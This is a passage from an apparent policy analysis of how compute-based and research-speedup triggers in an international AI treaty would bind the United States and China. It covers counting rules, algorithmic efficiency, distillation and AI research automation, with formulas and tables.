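These figures assume that both countries' largest runs grow at the same rate and that the leading developer in each uses the same share of national computing power for one run. They also assume that neither side changes its plans because of the trigger, although a developer would have a strong reason to stop just below the threshold if crossing it were burdensome.

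If growth rates differ, the follower's rate and the ratio on the day the leader crosses determine the head start. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, makes a similar distinction for capabilities, between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. A head start is the second kind of gap, so it depends on a forecast. If the ratio were 10 when the United States crossed but Chinese runs then grew only threefold a year, China would need 25 months instead of 17.

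Release dates offer a rough check on the formula. At 10²⁵ FLOP the observed head start was ten months, which implies a ratio of about four at fivefold annual growth. At 10²⁶ no known Chinese model had followed Grok-3 by November 2026, 21 months later, which implies a ratio of at least 17. Chinese developers may have fallen further behind in access to chips, chosen smaller runs, or kept a larger run secret. Either of the first two explanations would mean that the 17-month estimate for the next threshold is too short.

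The American head start in compute is also longer than the Chinese lag in capability. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In the first section's example of an individual trigger with an open-ended halt, the follower only drew level. Under a compute trigger, China would draw level after about seven months and then have about ten more to move ahead before the trigger bound it too. This assumes that Chinese developers would not need newer American models to learn from.

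### Counting rules

Under the formula, a counting rule that doubles American totals relative to Chinese ones adds about five months to the head start at fivefold growth. If the ratio of American to Chinese totals is 10, a rule would have to raise Chinese totals tenfold relative to American ones to eliminate the head start.

Including post-training probably would not do that. If it doubled the size of American runs and added a tenth to Chinese ones, the head start would grow by four to five months. Closed developers do not publish how their compute divides between pre-training and post-training, so the head start could grow or shrink. But when a threshold is close to the size of a country's largest runs, even a small addition can determine whether a run crosses it, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. MIRI's draft counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. It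 also counts each low-precision operation as at least one operation, so a developer can't reduce its total by switching to a lower-precision number format.

Failed runs and experiments are a much larger category. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* examines OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Counting all of this compute would bring developers in both countries closer to the threshold. It would also shift the comparison from single runs to company budgets, where the gap may be wider. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If so, American companies would reach a given total even further ahead of Chinese ones. But if experiments were excluded, a developer could avoid counting a useful partial run by calling it an experiment.

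The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, is easier to bound. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. If a model of the same size wrote all the text and the developer kept all of it, generation would add about a third to the training compute. It would add more if the developer discarded most of the text or used a much larger model to write it.

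The counting rule that could change which country is bound first is the one for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, its teacher. Suppose a Chinese developer uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on the outputs of an American model that took 5 × 10²⁶. If the teacher's compute counts, the Chinese total is 5.5 × 10²⁶, and a threshold of 5.2 × 10²⁶ would bind China but not the United States. With a threshold below 5 × 10²⁶, the American developer would still cross first, but the gap would shrink to the time the Chinese developer needed to collect outputs and train on them.

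Such a rule would be very hard to apply. The Chinese developer would not know the teacher's training compute, and it might deny having used the teacher. Text from American models is all over the internet, so nearly every new model has learned something from them. The definition of a training run in MIRI's draft mentions neither synthetic data nor a teacher's compute.

A developer could also split one large run into several small ones. It might stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and continue later under another name, or train separate models and combine them. DeepSeek already does something like the latter for ordinary technical reasons. It trained specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. An agreement could close this loophole by counting all the compute that contributed to a model, including the compute used to train earlier models and specialists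 it was built from. Otherwise, American developers would be able to use the loophole first, since they would reach the threshold first.

It is legally unclear which state an offshore training run would count against. MIRI's draft forbids each party to let "any entity within its jurisdiction" exceed the thresholds. If a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, China has jurisdiction over the company and Malaysia over the building. The run would count against China under a rule based on the developer's state, but against nobody if the rule were based on the host state and Malaysia had not joined. Suppose rented chips let the leading Chinese developer carry out runs 50% larger than it could at home. Ignoring offshore runs would then raise a ratio from 10 to 15 and lengthen the head start by three months, provided that American developers kept their own runs at home. They might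 not, because the same rule would let them avoid the trigger by moving abroad. The November export rule on rented computing power goes by the customer's headquarters, and negotiators could use it as a model for the stricter approach of counting runs against the developer's state.

### Compute as a sign of automated research

The main argument for a compute trigger is that developers can estimate training compute before they start training. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain it. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

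The early figure is only as reliable as the developer's own report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on self-reported compute and that none has an independent technical way to check it. Advance estimates can also miss post-training that the developer decides on later. It seems inspectors could solve both problems by monitoring the chips, but Ansari finds that the hardware most useful for verifying a treaty is also the least developed.

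Supporters also argue that outsiders can check compute because large runs need large buildings, but how well this works depends heavily on the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, unless someone has deliberately hidden them, and may miss smaller ones. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, 10²⁵ in a month, 10²⁶ in nine or ten months and 10²⁷ in about eight years. A developer could therefore most easily cheat on the low thresholds, which are the ones that would bind both states together. A threshold of 10²⁷ would be much easier to police but would probably bind the United States first. These limits are not firm, since Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a developer could link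 several small sites.

However, training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Grok 4 had the largest known training run, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a fiftieth as much compute as Grok 4, but DeepSeek claims better results than GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and puts itself three to six months behind the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have applied to Grok-3 in early 2025 but would not apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026.

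MIRI accepts that compute tracks capability only roughly, so it sets the threshold low and restricts research into better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the trigger but lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute. Both approaches address the weak link between compute and capability, and therefore the falling compute needs that the next section examines. They do less about the weak link between compute and automation, because a company can still automate its research without enlarging its biggest training run.

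## What does algorithmic efficiency change?

Better training methods let a Chinese developer match an American model with a smaller training run, so a compute trigger can fail to bind China even after it has caught up. How long China remains unbound depends on how fast the methods improve and whether both countries have them.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. Suppose that in 2027 a developer needs a third of the compute it needed in 2026 to reach a given test score. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 then counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2026 terms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece from its newsletter, argues that most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

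A compute threshold counts raw operations, so the best model that can be trained under it improves every year as algorithms become more efficient. The table shows how much compute it would take to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, at three rates of efficiency improvement.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
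| 6× | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

If algorithmic efficiency rose tenfold each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model in two years without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft treaty. MIRI wants to restrict research to prevent this, and inspectors would probably allow monitored runs to use only methods that predate the agreement. MIRI admits that this is still a gamble, since existing methods might already be enough. Without controls on research, the threshold would have to fall each year by the same factor as efficiency rises, and negotiators would have to agree on that factor.

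### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from below 2× to 60×, partly because researchers are measuring different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, which researchers can measure by comparing models with similar scores but different release dates. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. It is harder to measure because researchers must estimate how well a developer using the old methods would have done with far more compute.

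The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then found the growth rates that best fitted hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The result covers only pre-training and is now mainly of historical interest. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

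Models can outgrow a test within months, which makes it hard to compare them over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, giving each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number. A model's predicted score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI gives the paper's main estimate of the efficiency gain as 6 times a year, but other analyses of the data gave 10 and 20 times.

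MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls. Its author, Aaron Scher, took about a dozen score levels on a widely used index of AI capability. For each level, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to show how fast the minimum fell. The median decline across levels was 16-fold per year, while a weighted average, using weights Scher chose himself, was about 60-fold.

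The individual results ranged from 2 to about 30,000, which suggests that the method is fragile. A commenter objected that two American models with unusually inefficient training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-3, largely explained the result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other problems remain, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and training compute leaves out the additional computing that newer models do as they answer. Even so, the commenter forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about thirteenfold in a year.

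| Source | Yearly gain | Range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 1.5–64× | frontier, pre-training only |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2–50× | frontier, mostly pre-training |
| Epoch AI (author's best guess) | 10× | 2–50× | all training, including post-training |
| IFP | at least 10× | – | a mixture, as explained below |
| MIRI | 16× or 60× | 2–200× | catch-up |

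The first range is wider than in the original paper because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. MIRI's range is for Scher's overall guess of 20 times a year, which also draws on earlier research.

IFP's figure includes gains from post-training, extra computing when the model is used, and software that lets the model use tools. IFP describes the figure as a measure of pre-training efficiency but uses it to argue that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread to other developers, so it serves as a catch-up estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes two lower figures, a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from a study of open-model prices.

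### The capability lag

The previous section's formula gives the head start in compute. A similar formula gives the capability lag. Suppose the leader has just trained a model with C FLOP. The follower's largest run is C ÷ r, and it grows by a factor of g each year. Meanwhile, the compute needed to match the leader's model falls by a factor of a each year. After t years the follower can use (C ÷ r) × gᵗ and needs C ÷ aᵗ. The two are equal when (g × a)ᵗ = r, so

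capability lag in years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g × a)

With a ratio of 10, fivefold growth in compute and a threefold efficiency gain, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The next table gives the lag for other ratios and efficiency gains, with the same compute growth.

| Ratio of US to Chinese runs | Head start under the compute trigger | Lag, 3× gain | Lag, 6× gain | Lag, 10× gain | Lag, 16× gain |
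|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 20 months | 16 months | 14 months | 13 months |

The formula should use a catch-up rate because the follower only has to match a model that already exists. This favours the higher estimates, but the choice of estimate matters less than one would expect from the dispute. When the ratio is 10, raising the gain from 3 to 60 cuts the lag from 10 months to 5.

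In practice, Chinese models trail American ones by seven or eight months, which is close to these results. This only weakly supports the formula, because several combinations of inputs fit the same lag. If the lag is seven months, a compute ratio of 7 implies an efficiency gain of about 6x a year, while a ratio of 16 implies about 23x.

Suppose an individual compute trigger is in force, the ratio is 10 and the yearly gain is 6. The United States crosses the threshold in month 0. A Chinese developer matches the model that crossed it in month 8, but the trigger does not bind China until month 17, nine months later. This gap is seven months with a gain of 3 and ten months with a gain of 10. When China crosses the threshold, its run uses as much compute as the American one did, but with methods that are 17 months more advanced. At a yearly gain of 6, that gives it 13 times the effective compute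 of the American run.

Under an individual trigger, a complete halt to progress would let China overtake the United States after month 8. If the agreement only forbade larger runs, American developers could keep training new models at the threshold with the latest methods. Chinese developers would have the same methods but smaller runs, so they would remain behind until month 17, when the trigger would bind them too. A limit on run size therefore protects the leader's position much better than a halt does, but it also permits much more progress.

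A halt by American companies could also slow China. Chinese developers learn from American models and publications, and the supply of both would end if American companies stopped work. The efficiency gain might then drop just as China caught up, and China would need longer to pull ahead than the formula implies.

Slower growth in compute would lengthen the unbound period. If runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, with a sixfold efficiency gain, the capability lag would be 10 months, but the compute trigger would take 30 months to reach China. The unbound period would more than double, to 20 months.

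The formula also treats capability as a single quantity that depends on training. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since they found Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A follower could match the leader's overall score and still be behind at AI research, or have a lower overall score and not be behind at AI research.

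### Do Chinese developers get more from each operation?

The formula assumes that both countries' methods are equally good. The low costs that Chinese companies report have led many people to think that China's methods are better. In its technical report on V3, published in December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

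DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That works out to about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is an ordinary rate. The run was cheap because it used relatively few operations, not because each operation was unusually cheap.

DeepSeek said the total excluded earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 it reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3. Neither figure covers everything a rival starting from nothing would have to pay for.

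The same applies to Moonshot. CNBC reported in November 2025, citing an unnamed source, that the company had spent $4.6 million to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2. Moonshot replied that the number was not official and that much of the real cost was research and experiments. The number is plausible for a final run alone, since K2's 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $4.2 million on chips that rent for $2 an hour and each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

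A better test of efficiency is how much compute each country's developers need for similar results. Llama 3.1-405B took more than eleven times as much compute as V3, which came out five months later and which DeepSeek described as stronger. But Llama represents American methods poorly if, as Scher's commenter claimed, it is widely seen as using compute to make up for inefficient training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is a fairer comparison. MIRI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and DeepSeek-R1 about 4 × 10²⁴, and describes both as near the frontier of their time. The leading closed American models would be the best comparison, but their training compute is usually secret.

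Chinese developers have found or improved some efficient methods. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, needed about half as much compute as the standard procedure to reach the same performance. But the American researcher Keller Jordan had introduced Muon a few months earlier, and Moonshot published its improvements, so American companies can use them too.

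Methods spread less freely from American companies to Chinese ones than the reverse. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023. They expected advances at closed companies to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and independent rediscovery. A lasting Chinese advantage is therefore less likely than a lasting American one, because American companies can read what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish while keeping their own discoveries secret.

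Still, if Chinese developers did get twice as much from each operation, a compute ratio of 10 would have the effect of a ratio of 5. With a sixfold yearly gain, the capability lag would fall from 8 months to about 6. The compute trigger would still take 17 months to reach China because it ignores efficiency, so the unbound period would grow from 9 months to more than 11. If American developers had the twofold advantage instead, the lag would be between 10 and 11 months. China would need a tenfold advantage to eliminate the lag, and nothing in the public record suggests one that large.

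### Distillation

Distillation can appear to produce a very large gain in efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The saving is real for the student's developer, but researchers who count only the student's compute record a gain of about thirtyfold that no developer could have achieved unless someone had already trained the teacher.

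Distillation helps a developer reproduce capabilities that a stronger model already has, which is one reason why catch-up estimates exceed frontier ones. Epoch AI notes that it doesn't help the developer with the largest training runs reach higher capabilities. During a halt, a Chinese company could therefore use distillation to match the halted American model, but it would have to make further progress by other means.

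IFP cites an American industry estimate that preventing Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven months to the American lead, which it puts at eight months. The lead would then be about 15 months, close to the 17-month head start under the compute trigger, and distillation would account for most of the difference between eight months and 17. But at a compute ratio of 10, the formula gives a 15-month lag only if efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, which is lower than any of the estimates above. Either the industry estimate is too high or Chinese developers would benefit much less from general progress than the formula assumes. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in a high figure, since they want the government to help stop distillation.

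DeepSeek denies that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In material accompanying the *Nature* paper, it acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which may contain text written by other companies' AI systems. Outsiders cannot tell from the finished model whether the copying was deliberate, because accidental exposure can leave similar traces. Epoch AI thinks it is unsurprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, so quickly if efficiency improves severalfold each year, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved".

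Export controls can limit distillation even though it needs little compute. IFP says the smaller a Chinese model is relative to its American teacher, the less it can learn from it. A higher compute ratio would then increase the lag both by limiting China's own training and by making distillation less effective. The formula includes only the first effect, so it may underestimate the lag at a ratio of 100.

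### Gains that appear only at large scale

The calculations so far assume that a better method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, but only a twenty-ninth as much to reach a lower level, which takes larger runs.

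Most of the later improvements the researchers tested saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not grow with scale. When they extended their results to 2023 training budgets, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. For small runs, they estimated a total gain of less than 100-fold. Developers with the most compute have therefore gained most from the same inventions.

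The paper also creates a problem for the capability-lag formula. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models with the same modern design. The models' efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the newer design's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, but it does not rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A Chinese developer trying to match an American transformer gains nothing from this apparent progress, since the American developer already uses the same design. If all measured progress were of this kind, a in the formula would be 1 and the capability lag would be 17 months, the same as the head start in compute.

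That extreme is unlikely. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

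A later experiment found small gains that do not depend on increasing scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on these combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, newer data gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period, and newer designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Combining the newest of both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year. The formula would then give a lag of about 13 months at a ratio of 10. Patel and Han expect the true rate to be higher because their runs were tiny, their tests were easy, and they did not study synthetic data or reinforcement learning.

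Scale also affects how well a low threshold would hold back progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use, because some methods look unimpressive until someone tries them in a large run. Under a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, the capability of permitted models might therefore grow more slowly than the first table suggests. A threshold of 10²⁷ would slow discovery less, since both countries could still experiment far above the scale of today's Chinese models.

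Efficiency gains do not by themselves remove the leader's advantage, even when every developer gets the same proportional gain. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which more developers reach a given level of performance because it costs less. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same money buys a better model, so the developer with the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody else has. They expect large investors to keep discovering new capabilities first, unless performance reaches a ceiling.

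A complete halt would act as such a ceiling. The country that crossed the threshold would lose the performance effect, while its rival would keep the access effect. Efficiency gains normally help both countries, but they would then help only the one not yet bound.

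## Whom does a research-speedup trigger bind first?

A research-speedup trigger would probably bind the United States first, because its developers have better models and more computing power for experiments. The order is less certain than under a compute trigger. It depends on whether AI labour can make up for scarce chips, and estimates disagree. It also depends on how negotiators measure speedup, because a trigger that used the raw pace of capability gains as a convenient substitute could bind China first.

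### Three substitutes for speedup

Research speedup compares AI progress with what it would have been without AI assistance, which nobody can observe. Developers usually publish figures that are easier to collect.

The best-known measure is the share of code that AI writes, which Anthropic puts at over 80%. If coding takes up 30% of a research project and AI writes 80% of the code ten times as fast as people would, AI speeds up 24% of the project. The whole project then takes 78% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.28 times.

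Another is output per researcher. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). More lines of code do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Output per researcher also rises if a company does the same research with fewer people, even though progress is no faster.

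The third substitute is the raw pace of capability gains, meaning how much a developer's models improve in a given period. More chips, more staff or copying a rival can raise that pace without AI doing any research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. The table lists the six most relevant to speedup.

| Metric | What it could show | Why it is not enough |
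|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | time saved on each kind of task | people misjudge their own productivity |
| Trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams | the effect of AI on set tasks | the tasks are artificial, and results depend on the participants' skill |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | progress itself | other causes can produce the same fall |
| Researchers' use of time | a shift from writing code to directing and checking AI | time spent is not output |
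| Share of compute used to run AI systems internally | the scale of automated work | cheaper models and changes in demand also alter it |
| Compute as a share of research spending | machines replacing labour | larger training runs also raise it |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend using the metrics together. They warn that automation figures can be high even when research has not sped up, and that automating the last human task, such as setting the direction of research, might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. For example, if AI did its share of the work a thousand times as fast as people, increasing that share from 90% to 99% would raise the overall speedup from about 10 times to about 91 times.

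### A twofold threshold

Suppose an agreement sets the threshold at a speedup of two. Let a be the share of research time that AI can accelerate, measured before AI is introduced, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. The rest takes as long as before, so

research speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a ÷ s)

If s is 10, a developer with an a of 0.8 has a speedup of about 3.6, well above the threshold. With the same AI tools, a developer with an a of 0.5 has a speedup of about 1.8, below the threshold. Even with better tools, its speedup would stay below two, because half its work would still go at the old speed (Amdahl's law).

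A shortage of chips can lower a. Suppose an American developer spends 80 days of a project thinking and coding and 20 days waiting for experiments to run. A Chinese developer with a quarter as much computing power for the same experiments would wait 80 days, so its a would be 0.5. The next table extends the example to the three compute ratios used earlier.

| Developer | Days waiting for experiments | a | Speedup if s = 10 | s needed for a twofold speedup |
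|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 20 | 0.80 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Chinese, ratio of 3 | 60 | 0.57 | 2.1 | 8 |
| Chinese, ratio of 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 1.8 | cannot reach it |
| Chinese, ratio of 10 | 200 | 0.29 | 1.3 | cannot reach it |
| Chinese, ratio of 100 | 2,000 | 0.04 | 1.0 | cannot reach it |

On these assumptions, the trigger would never bind China if export controls kept the ratio at 10. The Chinese developer would also progress much more slowly, so this exemption would be less valuable than the one it might get under a compute trigger.

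The assumption that both developers run the same experiments is doubtful, because a company that trains smaller models can test its ideas in smaller experiments. If a Chinese developer had a tenth of the computing power and needed experiments only a tenth as large, it would wait 20 days, like the American one, and have the same speedup. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other runs that did not produce a released model, and that the proportions at Chinese companies are similar. The similar proportions suggest that Chinese developers have scaled down both experiments and final runs, but they do not show how long researchers there wait for results.

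### Can AI labour replace experiments?

The formula also assumes that researchers cannot use extra labour to reduce the number of experiments they need. But they might design experiments more carefully or drop bad ideas before testing them. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions and above one when each can readily replace the other.

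Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They examined how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second, which replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, gave −0.10. The elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

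The two models give different results because the price of a computing operation fell while the size of frontier AI models grew. Companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. But the cost of near-frontier experiments rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

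An elasticity above one would reverse the effect of scarce chips. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in research labour would speed up research for the American developer in the example above. The formula for a twofold threshold corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

| Compute for experiments | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the American developer | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
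| A quarter as much | 1.8 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| A tenth as much | 1.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |

In the last column, the developer with the fewest chips gains most, because it benefits most from replacing experiments with AI labour. China could then reach a twofold speedup with weaker AI systems than the United States would need, which might offset China's capability lag. However, AI researchers also need chips, so a Chinese developer might be unable to increase its research labour tenfold. If the elasticity were zero, extra labour would add nothing once experiments limited progress, and the trigger might bind neither country.

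The data are too weak to choose between these outcomes. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio were constant, getting its value wrong would matter little, but a changing ratio could distort both results, especially the second. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and their data on DeepSeek cover only 2023 and 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity between zero and one for research tasks, but its model omits limits on experimental compute.

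### Returns to research effort

Doing research twice as fast does not necessarily double the rate of AI progress. Parallel teams may duplicate each other's work, and good ideas may become harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues represent both effects in a standard model from the economics of innovation:

rate of improvement in software = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here, A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, λ measures how much faster progress becomes when labour increases, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. The paper's values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research.

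If λ is 1.40, which is above the maximum of one that Whitfill and Wu assume, the developer with a 1.8-fold increase in research effort makes progress 2.3 times as fast and crosses the threshold after all. If duplication is severe and λ is 0.5, even the developer with a 3.6-fold increase makes progress 1.9 times as fast and stays below the threshold. Since each developer in the example could be on either side of the threshold, a treaty would have to specify whether the threshold is twice as much research effort or twice the rate of progress.

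After full automation, if the ratio of λ to β, called the returns to research effort, exceeds one, each software improvement adds enough automated labour to speed up the next. The central estimates for the three fields are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below one. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that companies were rapidly adding compute during the period these estimates cover. Some gains attributed to research may have come from the extra compute, in which case the true ratio is lower.

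On the central estimates, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 17 months of full automation. The same model implies that the pace would double in nine or ten months. By the time a country eight months behind on the same path reached the twofold threshold, an unrestricted leader would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today. An individual trigger that halted the leader at a twofold speedup would therefore take away the most valuable months of its lead. This calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, so it is close to the fastest case.

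### What developers have measured

The next table takes three reported productivity figures as the value of s and puts them into the formula.

| Reported figure | s | Speedup if a = 0.8 | Speedup if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, 2026 | 1.4–2 | 1.3–1.7 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

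The survey by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, implies that a twofold trigger would not yet bind the United States, while the estimates by Anthropic's staff imply that it might already do so. Both surveys rely on people's judgement of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They also cite a study by METR researchers that found AI tools reduced the productivity of experienced open-source programmers. That study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but it shows why negotiators should not rely on self-reports alone.

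According to Anthropic, AI systems did 26% of the research and development work by themselves in August 2026. This figure is also hard to convert into a speedup. If that work would otherwise have taken 26% of research time and AI did it instantly, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps people with the remaining 74%, or lower because AI may be taking over the quickest tasks first.

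OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. The figure shows that OpenAI uses AI far more, but not how much faster its research has become.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without additional people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the common scale from the previous section. In their model, the loop sustains itself if a one-point gain on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated, research would have become only about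 9% more productive per point. A twofold rise, the top of METR's range, would mean about 4% per point.

A trigger set at a twofold speedup could therefore apply well before progress became self-sustaining. This would give governments time to act, but the trigger could also bind a state whose acceleration was about to fade. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough and that the gain per point seems to be rising.

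None of the productivity figures collected is for a Chinese developer, so any estimate of the head start has to rest on assumptions. If Chinese developers benefited from a given model as much as American ones do, they would reach the threshold seven or eight months later, which is the capability lag. If scarce chips lowered their a to 0.57, as in the example with a compute ratio of 3, they would need an s of 8 where the American developer needed 2.7. Going by Anthropic's staff, s rose from about one in February 2025 to four in April 2026. At that rate, s would take 11 months to triple from 2.7 to 8. Adding the four-month capability lag calculated earlier for a ratio of 3 gives a head start of about 15 months. A ratio of 2 would shorten the head start considerably, and a ratio of 4 or more would make it indefinite.

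### The missing baseline

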